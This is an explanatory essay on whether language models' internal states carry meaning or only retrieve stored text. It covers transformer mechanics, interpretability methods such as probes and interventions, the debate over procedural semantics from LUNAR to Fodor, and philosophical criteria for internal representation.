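# Do the internal computations of language models carry meaning, or only retrieve stored text?

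## What is in dispute when a language model answers a request?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, given the text that comes before them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models. Engineers set up a network of simple numerical units, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Because engineers do not write the rules by which the model picks its words, people have to study the trained network to find out what it does inside. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

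A good language model continues the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". This raises two questions. The first is whether the network found a stored item or worked the answer out. The second is whether anything in the network was, at any point, about the tower or about Paris. People tend to conflate these questions when they use phrases like "mere pattern matching" and "real understanding", and much of the dispute over language models comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to the other.

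### From the sentence to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. The first step is to cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Eiffel" may well be split into several tokens, but for simplicity we count each word here as one token, for a total of eight.

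Each token has a number that identifies one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) with 512 entries in the original transformer and up to tens of thousands in large models. This step is strictly lookup, because the model produces the output by finding the stored item that matches the input. The row for "Tower" is the same in "Eiffel Tower" as in "Tower Bridge". The original transformer also adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence, since word order would otherwise be lost.

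*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a model that goes straight from the embedding to a prediction. Such a model can use only the current token, so at best it can learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". That helps little after "of", so to predict "Paris" there, a model needs information from the position of "Eiffel" to reach the position of "of".

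The layers in between make this possible. Every position carries a vector through the whole stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 of them), and each layer takes in the current vector and adds its own result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it contains

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

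where $h_0$ is the embedding, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are what the two parts of layer $k$ have added, the attention part and the feed-forward part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because the stream is a sum, researchers can take it apart again and ask how much any one component contributed to "Paris".

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work side by side, eight in the original model. From the stream vector $h$ at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query $q = W_Q h$, a key $k = W_K h$ and a value $v = W_V h$. The head then compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of the value that goes with it the head carries over. With the queries, keys and values of all positions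 stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ holds one matching score for every pair of positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing so large that training slows down. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to one. A mask gives later positions a weight of zero.

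Suppose a head at "of" scores "Tower" 3, "city" 1 and each of the other six tokens 0. Softmax converts these scores to weights of about 70% for "Tower", 9% for "city" and 3.5% for each of the rest. The head mixes the eight value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at "of". The information from "Tower" may include something about "Eiffel", because an earlier layer may already have moved it one place to the right.

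Attention only partly resembles database retrieval, even though "query", "key" and "value" are also database terms. A database returns the record whose key matches the query, while an attention head returns a blend of all the values, which the model has already computed from the same sentence. We therefore can't tell from the shared terms whether the answer was retrieved.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. In the original design it is

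$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

which stretches the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, sets every negative entry to zero, and squeezes the result back to 512. Newer models use refined versions of both parts. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while the feed-forward layers often transform it and supply stored facts, which is why studies of factual recall pay them so much attention.

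After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "of" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Paris" has the highest probability, the program usually appends it and repeats the process on the longer text.

### Features, probes and interventions

One could in principle write out the entire model as a single enormous function, but Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that this would not explain why the model gave a particular answer to a particular sentence. Researchers therefore look for larger units in the activations, the numbers the model computes for a given input.

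A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing or property. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. A text can refer to the bridge by name, by a description such as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", or in any of hundreds of languages. A feature for the bridge would respond to all of these, and would respond less to other bridges and other sights of San Francisco. Otherwise, it might just be a feature for bridges or landmarks. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if strengthening or suppressing it also changes the model's behaviour in a matching way.

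A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's activations. To test whether the vector at "Tower" carries information about the landmark's country, researchers would record such vectors for a few thousand landmarks, train the probe on some of them and test it on the others. A good score means that a suitable decoder can recover the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

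Researchers study how a model uses its internal states through causal intervention, which means changing a state on purpose and seeing how the output changes. *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes one such procedure using the Eiffel Tower sentence. The experimenter adds random noise to the embedding of "Eiffel", which spoils the prediction, and then restores, one place at a time, the state that the network had when it processed the clean sentence. If restoring a state brings back "Paris", the answer depends on something that state carries, but the test doesn't show what the state is about, if anything.

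### The state and what it is about

Philosophers distinguish a content from its vehicle, the item that carries it. The semantic content of a state or expression is what it is about and how it represents that thing, so it can be correct or mistaken. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. In the printed sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the vehicle is a few centimetres of ink, which is neither true nor false. The content is the claim that the tower is in Paris, which is true and has no length. A French sentence or a spoken one can carry the same content in a different vehicle.

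In a transformer, the candidates for vehicles are vectors and directions among them. Every step from embedding to final score operates on these vehicles and can be described without mentioning a tower or a city. That does not show that the network has no content, though some people think it does. A brain can also be described as cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals, and few conclude from this that nobody thinks about Paris. Sceptics therefore need another reason why these vehicles lack content, while defenders need a reason why they have it and must also show that they are representations, which are vehicles that have content and that the system uses because of it.

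If a language model's states have content, that content might be about the world or only about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates the difference between using a word and mentioning it with two sentences. "Jim went to Paris" is about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" is about his name. A state in a language model might likewise be about the city of Paris or about the token "Paris", which often follows the words "the city of". Because basic training scores the model only on tokens, one can accept that its states have content and still hold that all of it is about words. The line between use and mention is also disputed, and some sentences do both. If someone reports that the mayor called the tower "a useless monstrosity", the quoted words both describe the tower and show which words the mayor chose.

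### Two questions, four cases

The question of retrieval and the question of content cut across each other, and each of the four combinations has a familiar example.

| | The states have content of their own | The states have no content of their own |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieved** | A person who remembers that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | A phone directory |
| **Computed** | A person who has forgotten the city, but knows that the tower went up for the World's Fair of 1889 and that Paris hosted it | A calculator whose symbols nobody interprets |

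The directory's entries mean something to the people who consult it, but only because people print and read them that way. This is derived content. The table's columns concern its opposite, original content.

Somebody might dig up a calculator with unknown marks on its keys, whose display changes according to a strict rule when someone presses them. It has far too many possible inputs to store a result for each, so it must work the results out. But no one has decided whether the marks stand for numbers, musical notes or nothing at all, so they lack even derived content, the meaning that people assign to symbols. A philosopher might object that the machine isn't doing sums until somebody reads the marks as numbers. That may be right, but the machine still isn't looking up stored results. In the 1970s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related objection to procedural semantics, the view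 that an expression's meaning is a procedure for using, checking or carrying it out.

Suppose an experiment traces "Paris" to a stored link between the tower and the city. That puts the answer in the top row but doesn't tell us which column it belongs in, because a person who remembers the fact has retrieved it too. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) liken it to the common worry that language models merely repeat memorised training text, but they point out that the models are not literally Blockheads, since they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Most people who hear of Blockhead feel that it understands nothing, but lookup cannot be the whole reason, because people also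 retrieve a stored fact when they remember a friend's birthday, and they understand what it means.

If researchers find that a model adds two numbers by a procedure that works for pairs it never saw in training, they have excellent evidence that it computes, but this doesn't establish that its internal states carry meaning. The calculator with the unknown marks could supply the same evidence. Likewise, a proof that a state is about Paris would not show whether the model had stored the answer or derived it. Traces of the mechanism and tests on new inputs can help settle whether an answer was stored or derived. Settling what a state is about also requires a theory of what makes it about one thing rather than another, and philosophers disagree on that theory.

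Most answers fall under more than one row of the table. A person who multiplies 17 by 24 recalls that 7 times 4 is 28 and works out the rest. A transformer begins by looking up stored values and ends with a score that may not be stored anywhere. Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanisms do a given job within a model, and expect to find crude and sophisticated ones together. It makes more sense to use the table to classify steps and states than whole systems.

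### The two positions, and whose claim it is

The first position is that a language model only retrieves and recombines stored text. Beckmann and Queloz reject this view but grant that it is the most parsimonious. The model's basic training consists of predicting the next token, which can partly be done by counting word sequences, such as how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a". In a subtler version, the model can also interpolate between memorised examples, so it can handle cases similar to them. Defenders of this position can add that the model's symbols lack grounding, a connection to the things they are about. Someone learning an unknown language with only a dictionary in that language would go from symbol to symbol in a circle. A model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position, with nothing to link its token "Paris" to the city.

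The second position distinguishes what training rewards from what it produces. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that a model was trained to predict tokens, that it only predicts tokens. They add that chatbots are trained further for other purposes. If many texts describe the same landmark in different ways, a model can predict them better by forming one internal state that all the descriptions activate. That state can then combine with others to produce answers. On this view, the state is about the landmark because it varies with facts about the landmark, through the people who wrote the texts, and affects the output in ways that suit those facts. The state can also misrepresent the landmark. Defenders of this view can accept that models memorise a great deal, and Beckmann and Queloz do not deny it.

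The first position joins two claims, that a model's answers come from storage and that its internal states have no content, and one can hold the second without the first. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from intentions. If a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so their sentences have no meaning and assert nothing. This argument would apply even to a model that computed every answer afresh.

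If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, "Paris" is not the model's own claim. It is more like an instrument reading, which can be reliable or unreliable but not sincere. They agree that readers can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such outputs, including where the tower is. Millière and Buckner report that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view. On this view, we speak literally when we say a model answered our question, and answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that the model answered has reason to accept that it has both. This argument relies heavily on how people talk, and a sceptic can reply that people also say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold.

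Even if a language model's internal states have content, that is not enough to make its output a claim. A person's visual system represents edges and distances without asserting anything, and a model could represent the Eiffel Tower's location without asserting where it is. If the model's answers change with the wording of the prompt, it is also doubtful that its states are beliefs. But content would allow us to compare the output with what the model represents, when otherwise we could compare it only with the tower's actual location. If the states represent the tower as being in Paris and the model outputs "Rome", the output conflicts with the representation, and a lie requires at least that conflict.

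## Can a procedure be the meaning of a sentence?

The calculator with unknown marks on its keys follows a strict procedure, but we can't learn from the procedure what the marks stand for. In the 1960s and 1970s, however, some of the people who built the first programs for answering questions in English thought a procedure might be a meaning. Their programs turned each question into a set of instructions and then carried the instructions out. They thought that if this was enough to answer a question, the instructions might be what the question means, a view called procedural semantics. Jerry Fodor's 1978 argument against it remains one of the clearest reasons to doubt that anyone can work out meaning from a mechanism.

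### From a question to a program

The computer scientist William Woods began this work in his 1967 doctoral thesis on airline timetables. Most question-answering programs then rearranged a question into a pattern and matched it against stored data, so each method depended on the layout of one database. Woods wanted a method that would work with any database, and he drew on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap had explained meaning through truth conditions, which are what has to be the case for a sentence to be true. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes how Woods wrote these conditions as procedures that a machine could run. On this view, the meaning of a statement is the procedure that determines whether it is true, and the meaning of a question is the procedure that computes its answer.

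LUNAR, the best known of his systems, let geologists type questions about the chemistry of the rocks that Apollo 11 brought back from the moon. It had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of chemical analyses with 13,000 entries. In a 1971 demonstration, it answered 78% of the questions correctly, and another 12% failed only because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary.

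Suppose a geologist asks whether sample S10046 contains silicon. The program first works out the grammar of the sentence, with S10046 as the subject, "contain" as the verb and "silicon" as the object. Then it looks for a rule that fits. One rule applies whenever the subject is a sample, the verb is "have" or "contain", and the object is a chemical element, oxide or isotope. This rule supplies a template with two gaps, (CONTAIN x y), and the program fills the gaps with the database's own names for the sample and for silicon, which the database lists as an oxide. The result is

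```
(TEST (CONTAIN S10046 SIO2))
```

which is also a small program in the programming language LISP. When the computer runs it, each of the two names yields a pointer, an internal item that marks where the computer holds other information. A procedure with the name CONTAIN takes the objects at the end of these pointers, checks the data and returns true or false. TEST then gives the answer as yes or no.

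"Every sample contains silicon" becomes a loop:

```
(FOR EVERY X / SAMPLE ; (CONTAIN X SIO2))
```

Here a routine goes through the samples one at a time, and CONTAIN checks each of them. The statement is true if no check fails. That result isn't stored, so the program has to compute it, as it does averages and counts. Woods points out that a program could instead use rules of inference to derive the answer from a general statement, such as that every sample contains some amount of each element, without examining any samples.

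Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which he wrote at MIT around 1970, conversed about a simulated table of coloured blocks and moved the blocks with a simulated arm. It turned the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into a search. It would find a block, check that it was red and that its sides were equal, and then look for a pyramid on top of it. In *Towards a procedural understanding of semantics* (1976), Winograd applied the same approach more generally, to the meanings of words and to reference, the relation between a word and the particular thing it picks out.

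The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird turned this engineering technique into a theory about people. His 1977 paper, also called *Procedural Semantics*, rests on the metaphor "compile and execute". Compiling a program means translating it from the language people write into the language the machine runs. Johnson-Laird proposes that a listener compiles a sentence into a mental program and then may or may not execute it. The two steps have to be separate because someone can understand "Close the window" without closing it. LUNAR ran every command, which Woods admits a more intelligent system would not always do. Woods also says that to know what a command means, one only needs to recognise when someone has carried it out. Most of us know what "Run a marathon in under three hours" means, although we have no procedure for doing it.

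### Which procedure is the meaning?

LUNAR's question about silicon in every sample raises a problem for the theory. If the meaning of a sentence is a procedure, a program that checks the samples one by one and a program that uses rules of inference would give the same sentence two different meanings. The philosopher Patrick Suppes accepts consequences of this kind in *Procedural Semantics*, a talk from 1979. He holds that, in its finest detail, the meaning of a word is a procedure or a collection of procedures, and is private to each person. Two gardeners may have different methods for deciding whether a flower is a hybrid, so at this level of detail they mean different things by the word. We get the property of being a hybrid by abstracting from the differences between such methods.

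To explain how people with private meanings can still talk to each other, Suppes borrows an idea from programming. Two programs can differ in length and running time but give the same result for every input in a certain range. Suppes calls such programs result-congruent. On his account, a speaker and a listener understand each other if the words call up procedures in them that are congruent enough for the purpose. A speaker who sees that this hasn't happened tries a paraphrase.

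His main example is a child of seven or eight who learns what "Add these numbers" means. Given a column with 5, 4 and 7 in it, a child following the procedure looks at the 5 and stores it, moves down to the 4, looks up 5 + 4 in a table of addition facts and keeps the 9. The child repeats these steps with the 7 to get 16, then writes 6 in the blank space below, moves one place to the left and writes 1. The teacher cannot access the child's inner program, but can build the new procedure from phrases the child can already follow, such as "Look at this number" and "Remember the number".

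This explains well how someone carries out a request, but it doesn't fully explain what the request is about. Every step in the list handles a printed digit or a remembered copy of one, and a child could follow the steps perfectly without knowing that "16" stands for the number of apples on the table. Suppes thinks that the child builds up the table of addition facts from counting, and that human procedures have intrinsic connections to perception and movement, connections that he found "artificial, awkward, and difficult" in computers. But if these connections make the difference, then meaning depends on how the symbols relate to things like apples, and the steps don't supply that relation.

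A theory that identifies meaning with a procedure also has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose a technician leaves out an entry, so the table lists no silicon for S10046 although the rock is full of it. LUNAR answers "no", and the geologist would call that answer false. But if the question meant "run CONTAIN on these two objects and report the result", the answer is correct, since the procedure ran without a fault. A defender could say that the real meaning is a better procedure, perhaps a competent chemical analysis of the rock. That may be true of the geologist, who knows what such an analysis is, but LUNAR contains no such procedure.

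### Fodor's translation argument

The best-known attack on procedural semantics is Jerry Fodor's *Tom Swift and his Procedural Grandmother* (1978). Fodor believed that people think in an inner language and that thinking is computation with its sentences, so he had no quarrel with internal symbols. What he denied was that compiling a sentence explains its meaning. The argument runs roughly as follows, with support for the third premise from the account of program terms that Brian Cantwell Smith, in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics*, gave four years later:

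1. A theory of meaning has to explain how sentences relate to the things they are about.
2. Procedural semantics explains the meaning of an English sentence by compiling it, and to compile a sentence is to translate it into the machine's language.
3. Expressions in the machine's language are about the machine. They pick out addresses in its memory, numerals, and formulas that it stores.
4. A translation tells us what a sentence is about only if we already know what the translation is about.
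5. Therefore, compiling a sentence about moon rocks either leaves it unexplained what the sentence is about, or turns it into a sentence about the contents of a computer.

The fourth premise is hard to deny. Someone can learn that the Hungarian sentence "A ház piros" translates into Finnish as "Talo on punainen" without knowing that both sentences are about a red house. Smith recalls that the philosopher David Lewis made this point before Fodor, when he objected to linguists who explained meaning by translating sentences into a special code. Lewis called the code "markerese", after the "semantic markers" that made it up, and denied that such a translation was semantics at all.

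The third premise needs more support, because LUNAR's designers certainly thought it dealt with moon rocks. Smith gives the example of a program that handles people's finances. Its data structures stand for people and their money, but the terms in the program stand for the data structures. Woods's description of LUNAR fits this distinction well. A name such as S10046 is defined by a procedure that yields a pointer to an "internal object in the computer's model of the world", and LUNAR's propositions are true or false "in the data base". Woods also notes that the procedure CONTAIN shares its name with the English verb only by an accident of convenient naming. If a programmer renamed it G17 throughout, LUNAR would give the same answers.

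Smith's example also shows a way to avoid the second half of the conclusion. If the program's terms stand for records and the records stand for rocks, then the compiled question may indirectly be about the rocks. But a record is the record of a particular rock because somebody at a laboratory analysed the sample, wrote its number on the results and typed them in. The record's content is derived from that person's work, and the program's procedures did not contribute to it.

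Woods's earlier airline system illustrates the same point. It produced formal interpretations for questions such as "What flights go from Boston to Washington?", but Woods never connected it to an actual database. The translation was complete, yet the resulting program had no data to search and no connection to actual flights. Hirst (1988), in *Semantic Interpretation and Ambiguity*, makes a similar complaint from the standpoint of an engineer who wants programs to reason and solve problems. He argues that the procedures in pure procedural semantics have no adequate interpretation, and that translating symbols into other symbols gives a program new ones "scarcely easier to deal with than the old ones". He doesn't object to this when a program only stores and retrieves database values.

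Procedural semantics still faces an objection if we give the machine a camera and say that "red" means a procedure that points the camera at a thing and checks for a certain reading. Daniel Dennett (1991) recounts in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* that Fodor also accused artificial intelligence of reviving phenomenalism, the old view that talk about objects is really talk about actual and possible sense experiences. The usual objection to phenomenalism applies to the camera too. A red block under blue light gives the wrong reading but is still red, and a white block under red light may give the reading for red. We could require normal light, but then we would need a test for normal light, and that test can fail too. The reading is evidence that the block is red, not the meaning of "red". The camera is still relevant, since a state may well be about red things partly because red things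 usually cause it, even if no fixed test defines "red". But theories of that kind are different from procedural semantics.

### Did Fodor attack a straw man?

Johnson-Laird replied the same year with *What's Wrong with Grandma's Guide to Procedural Semantics*, and Fodor answered with *In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird* (1979). Dennett says that Johnson-Laird accused Fodor of inventing straw men and demolishing them, and thinks that Johnson-Laird amply defended the charge. Dennett himself complains that Fodor refuted idealised versions of his opponents' claims from first principles and took little interest in the details of their programs.

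The straw man charge is partly right. The second premise mentions only compiling, but Johnson-Laird's metaphor also includes execution, and the programs were built to run. SHRDLU moves simulated blocks when it executes a request, and a person who executes "Pass the salt" moves actual salt. So the translation argument is strongest against LUNAR, where execution leads only to other stored items and a printed reply, and weaker against a robot or a child. But someone who relies on execution still has to say which of its many causes and effects settle what a symbol is about, since passing the salt also moves an arm and some air. The charge therefore weakens the second premise but doesn't meet the demand in the first.

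Dennett also has a point about Fodor's consistency. Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to a sentence in the inner language, and we can ask of that sentence what he asked of the compiled program: what makes it about salt? Dennett quotes Fodor's 1985 admission that there was "no adequate account" of how mental representations have meaning. In his 1979 rejoinder, Fodor also cites his 1963 paper with Jerrold Katz, which helped start the tradition that Lewis dismissed as markerese.

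None of this refutes the translation argument, since Fodor could admit that he needed an account of content too. But if people have an inner code, the argument applies to that code as well, and nobody concludes from this that people never think about salt. So the argument shows only that one explanation of content fails, not that a system lacks content.

Woods instead keeps truth conditions. He says that procedural semantics "picks up the chain" from the philosophers and carries it on to a procedure. On this reading, "S10046 contains silicon" is true if there is silicon in the rock, and how good a procedure CONTAIN is depends on how well its results match that fact. This solves the problem of the missing entry, because we can now call the answer false. It also avoids Fodor's objection, but the drawback is that the relation between the sentence and the rock comes from the truth conditions,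 and the procedure only inherits it.

Woods (1981), in *Procedural semantics as a theory of meaning*, later examined how well the idea accounts for the understanding of natural language. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, classifies that work as a version of conceptual role semantics, on which a symbol's meaning depends on its role in a whole system of thought. This theory is more ambitious than the one behind LUNAR, and the translation argument does not refute it.

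Johnson-Laird's later work gives procedures a more modest role. *Against logical form* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) proposes that people use word meanings, grammar and what they know to build mental models of the possibilities a sentence describes. One example is "If she played a musical instrument then she didn't play a flute". When told that she did play a flute, few people conclude that she didn't play a musical instrument, although a standard rule of logic permits it, because they know that a flute is one. On this theory, the procedures build and inspect the models, which stand for the situations. That seems to me better than treating the procedure as the meaning, but Fodor's question then applies to the models, which also need something to make them models of flutes.

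### Two kinds of import

Smith's own proposal is that the two sides were describing different things and that a full theory needs both. He separates the declarative import of an expression, which is what it stands for, from its procedural consequence, which is what happens when a machine or a mind processes it. His example is a LISP expression:

```
(+ 1 (PROG (SETQ A 2) A))
```

The inner part sets the variable A to 2 and passes 2 to the addition. The declarative import of the whole expression is the number three. Its procedural consequence is that the machine returns the numeral "3" and that A now has the value 2. The numeral is a mark inside the machine, unlike the number, which is not inside anything. The change to A is not part of what the expression stands for.

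Smith uses a different Greek letter for each relation involved. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are internal structures and $d_1$ is whatever $s_1$ stands for, we can write

$$\text{sentence} \xrightarrow{\;\Theta\;} s_1 \xrightarrow{\;\Psi\;} s_2, \qquad s_1 \xrightarrow{\;\Phi\;} d_1$$

Here $\Theta$ translates a sentence into the internal language, $\Psi$ is the processing, and $\Phi$ is declarative import. Compiling belongs to $\Theta$ and executing to $\Psi$, and Fodor objects that neither is $\Phi$.

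Logic shows why one would want to keep the relations apart. Let $\Psi(s_1, s_2)$ mean that the rules allow us to derive $s_2$ from $s_1$, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the sets of possible situations in which $s_1$ and $s_2$ are true. The rules are sound and complete if

$$\Psi(s_1, s_2) \;\equiv\; d_1 \subseteq d_2$$

that is, if we can derive $s_2$ exactly when it is true in every situation in which $s_1$ is true. From "S10046 contains silicon and olivine", for example, we may derive "S10046 contains silicon". Without $\Phi$ there are no sets $d_1$ and $d_2$, and we can't even ask whether the rules are any good. Smith calls an account of $\Psi$ alone empty for this reason.

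He also notes wide agreement that $\Psi$ does not determine $\Phi$. Suppose a restaurant's dishes and ingredients happened to correspond exactly to LUNAR's samples and oxides, so that a dish contained flour whenever the matching rock contained silicon. The same program with the same table could then answer questions about the menu, using the same internal steps.

What a symbol means can also depend partly on how it is processed. In the LISP example, the second A stands for two only because the machine has already processed the instruction that set it, so one can't say what A stands for without describing some of that processing. Smith therefore rejects the idea that a purely declarative theory is always enough. I think the defenders of procedural semantics were right that what a symbol does can help determine what it means.

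Smith counts a calculator as a computer, but not a car, because people take the calculator's parts to stand for numbers. He doesn't claim that computers supply $\Phi$ for themselves. He also points out that a LISP program can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, but has no way to state that x is 3. Both remarks concern the programs of 1982, whose symbols got their interpretations from programmers. In a neural network, no programmer assigns an interpretation to each internal state, so if those states have content, it must come from somewhere else.

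### From compilers to circuit diagrams

Fodor's argument was about compilers, but it applies fairly directly to the circuit diagrams that researchers now draw of language models. These diagrams have nodes for features or other components, and arrows that show how one node's activity raises or lowers another's. For the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, a node labeled "Eiffel Tower" might strengthen one labeled "Paris", which raises the score of the token "Paris". If the arrows are right, the diagram describes part of the model's processing, which is Smith's $\Psi$. But the arrows would stay the same if the labels were replaced with numbers, as with CONTAIN and G17.

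The comparison with LUNAR fails in two places. Woods could name his procedure whatever he liked, but researchers label a feature after seeing which texts activate it, so the label summarizes evidence and can be wrong. That evidence comes from outside the arrows, and a theory of content may be able to use it. The third premise also has no obvious counterpart. A machine language has a specification that maps its expressions to addresses and stored items, but nobody wrote one for the directions in a trained network's vectors. So we can't conclude that the network's states are only about the inside of the computer.

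The same arrows in a language model's circuit diagram could connect states that are about the tower, about the words people use for it, or about nothing. So even an accurate diagram doesn't establish by itself whether the model represents the tower. Settling that requires a further fact, such as what the states vary with or how training produced them.

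## What would show that an internal state represents something?

Researchers can fairly easily measure what a state varies with, but a state can vary with something without representing it. In an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), the number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but the tree doesn't use the rings to keep track of its age. The rings also can't misrepresent the age. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) treats information as whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, which makes it always true, unlike a representation, which may be false. Showing that a state in a language model represents something therefore takes more than a correlation.

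### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and turns them into experiments. On her proposal, a pattern of activations represents a property if

1. it carries information about the property,
2. the system uses this information to perform its task, and
3. the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

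Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children", and we want to know whether one of its layers represents the subject as singular. Harding tests for information with a probe. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activations, the amount of information is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the activations, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, in the usual measure (cross-entropy), can't be lower than $H(Z\mid h)$. If half of the subjects are singular, $H(Z)$ is one bit, so a probe with an error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

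Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and checking whether the output gets worse in the way they would expect. In Harding's example, the model first gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the output becomes 99% "was" and 1% "were", something else has gone wrong, because the model still treats the subject as singular. The removal also has to leave other information intact, since one vector can carry several contents. If it also scrambled the sentence's grammar, the model might fail for that reason. Harding checks for this by training probes for the other properties and confirming that their outputs hardly change.

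Testing for misrepresentation requires a case where the model fails. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes this to a state that marks "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift that state towards "noun" without changing the rest. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the state was misrepresenting the word. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes an error of this kind in a small network that compares items. Part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, which may help explain its wrong answer.

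### Must a representation lead to success?

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something, and leaves open whether they are necessary. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it.

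Without the requirement of a causal role, a state would represent everything it carries information about. A street map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but also about the ink the printer had in stock. People use the information about the streets to find their way and do nothing that depends on the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets.

Beckmann and Queloz summarise Yetman's view as requiring that exploitation explain successful performance, but his own condition is weaker. A map is still a map even if someone always holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. Yetman also leaves out Harding's misrepresentation criterion. He argues that neither correct nor incorrect representation explains success or failure on its own, since a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still serves a driver who stays on the highways.

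This is a good argument against treating success as the test of representation. But it doesn't show that a state could represent something without the possibility of error, and the faulty map is itself wrong. If having content means being correct or mistaken, we need some version of Harding's third criterion, even if mistakes don't always lead to failure.

Yetman argues more convincingly that Harding should not tie representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city, and a state that represents the Eiffel Tower should likewise matter for questions about the tower's height as well as its location.

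### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A probe may recover information that the model does not use. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about brains, where information that one area holds does not affect behaviour if no other part of the brain receives it.

The probe may also be working out the grammar itself. A model's activations preserve most of the input sentence, so a powerful enough probe could recover the sentence and analyze it from scratch. A good score would then reflect the probe's abilities rather than the model's. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where one person's ability to follow the clues doesn't mean that another person can. Researchers therefore prefer small, simple probes, because if a simple probe can use the information in the activations, the model probably can too.

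Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks as a further check. In a control task, researchers give each word an arbitrary label, so that "table" might always belong to group 1 and "run" to group 2. Nothing in the language connects the words to these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. If a probe of a given design does well on this task, its success on real grammar may also come from memorising. Harding explains that this matters because a probe stands in for the model's later layers, which presumably don't decode the information by memorising it.

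A failed probe is also weak evidence, because the later layers might read the information in a way the probe can't. Both authors therefore recommend trying several probes.

### What interventions add, and how they mislead

Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that the output depends on a state. The output must also change in a way that fits what the state is supposed to represent. If removing the information about singular and plural only made the model confuse dogs with horses, the state would affect the output, but not by representing number.

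Intervening on a state may have no effect even when the state matters, because networks often hold the same information in more than one place, and another component may make up for a missing one. Researchers can at least run a model on the same input as often as they like and remove a different state each time.

A more serious problem is that an intervention's dramatic effect can be misleading. Harding warns that a change can move a vector so far from its usual values that the later layers behave strangely, and that the effect may grow from layer to layer. The experiment then shows how the model responds to a state it never normally enters, which may have little to do with how it handles ordinary text.

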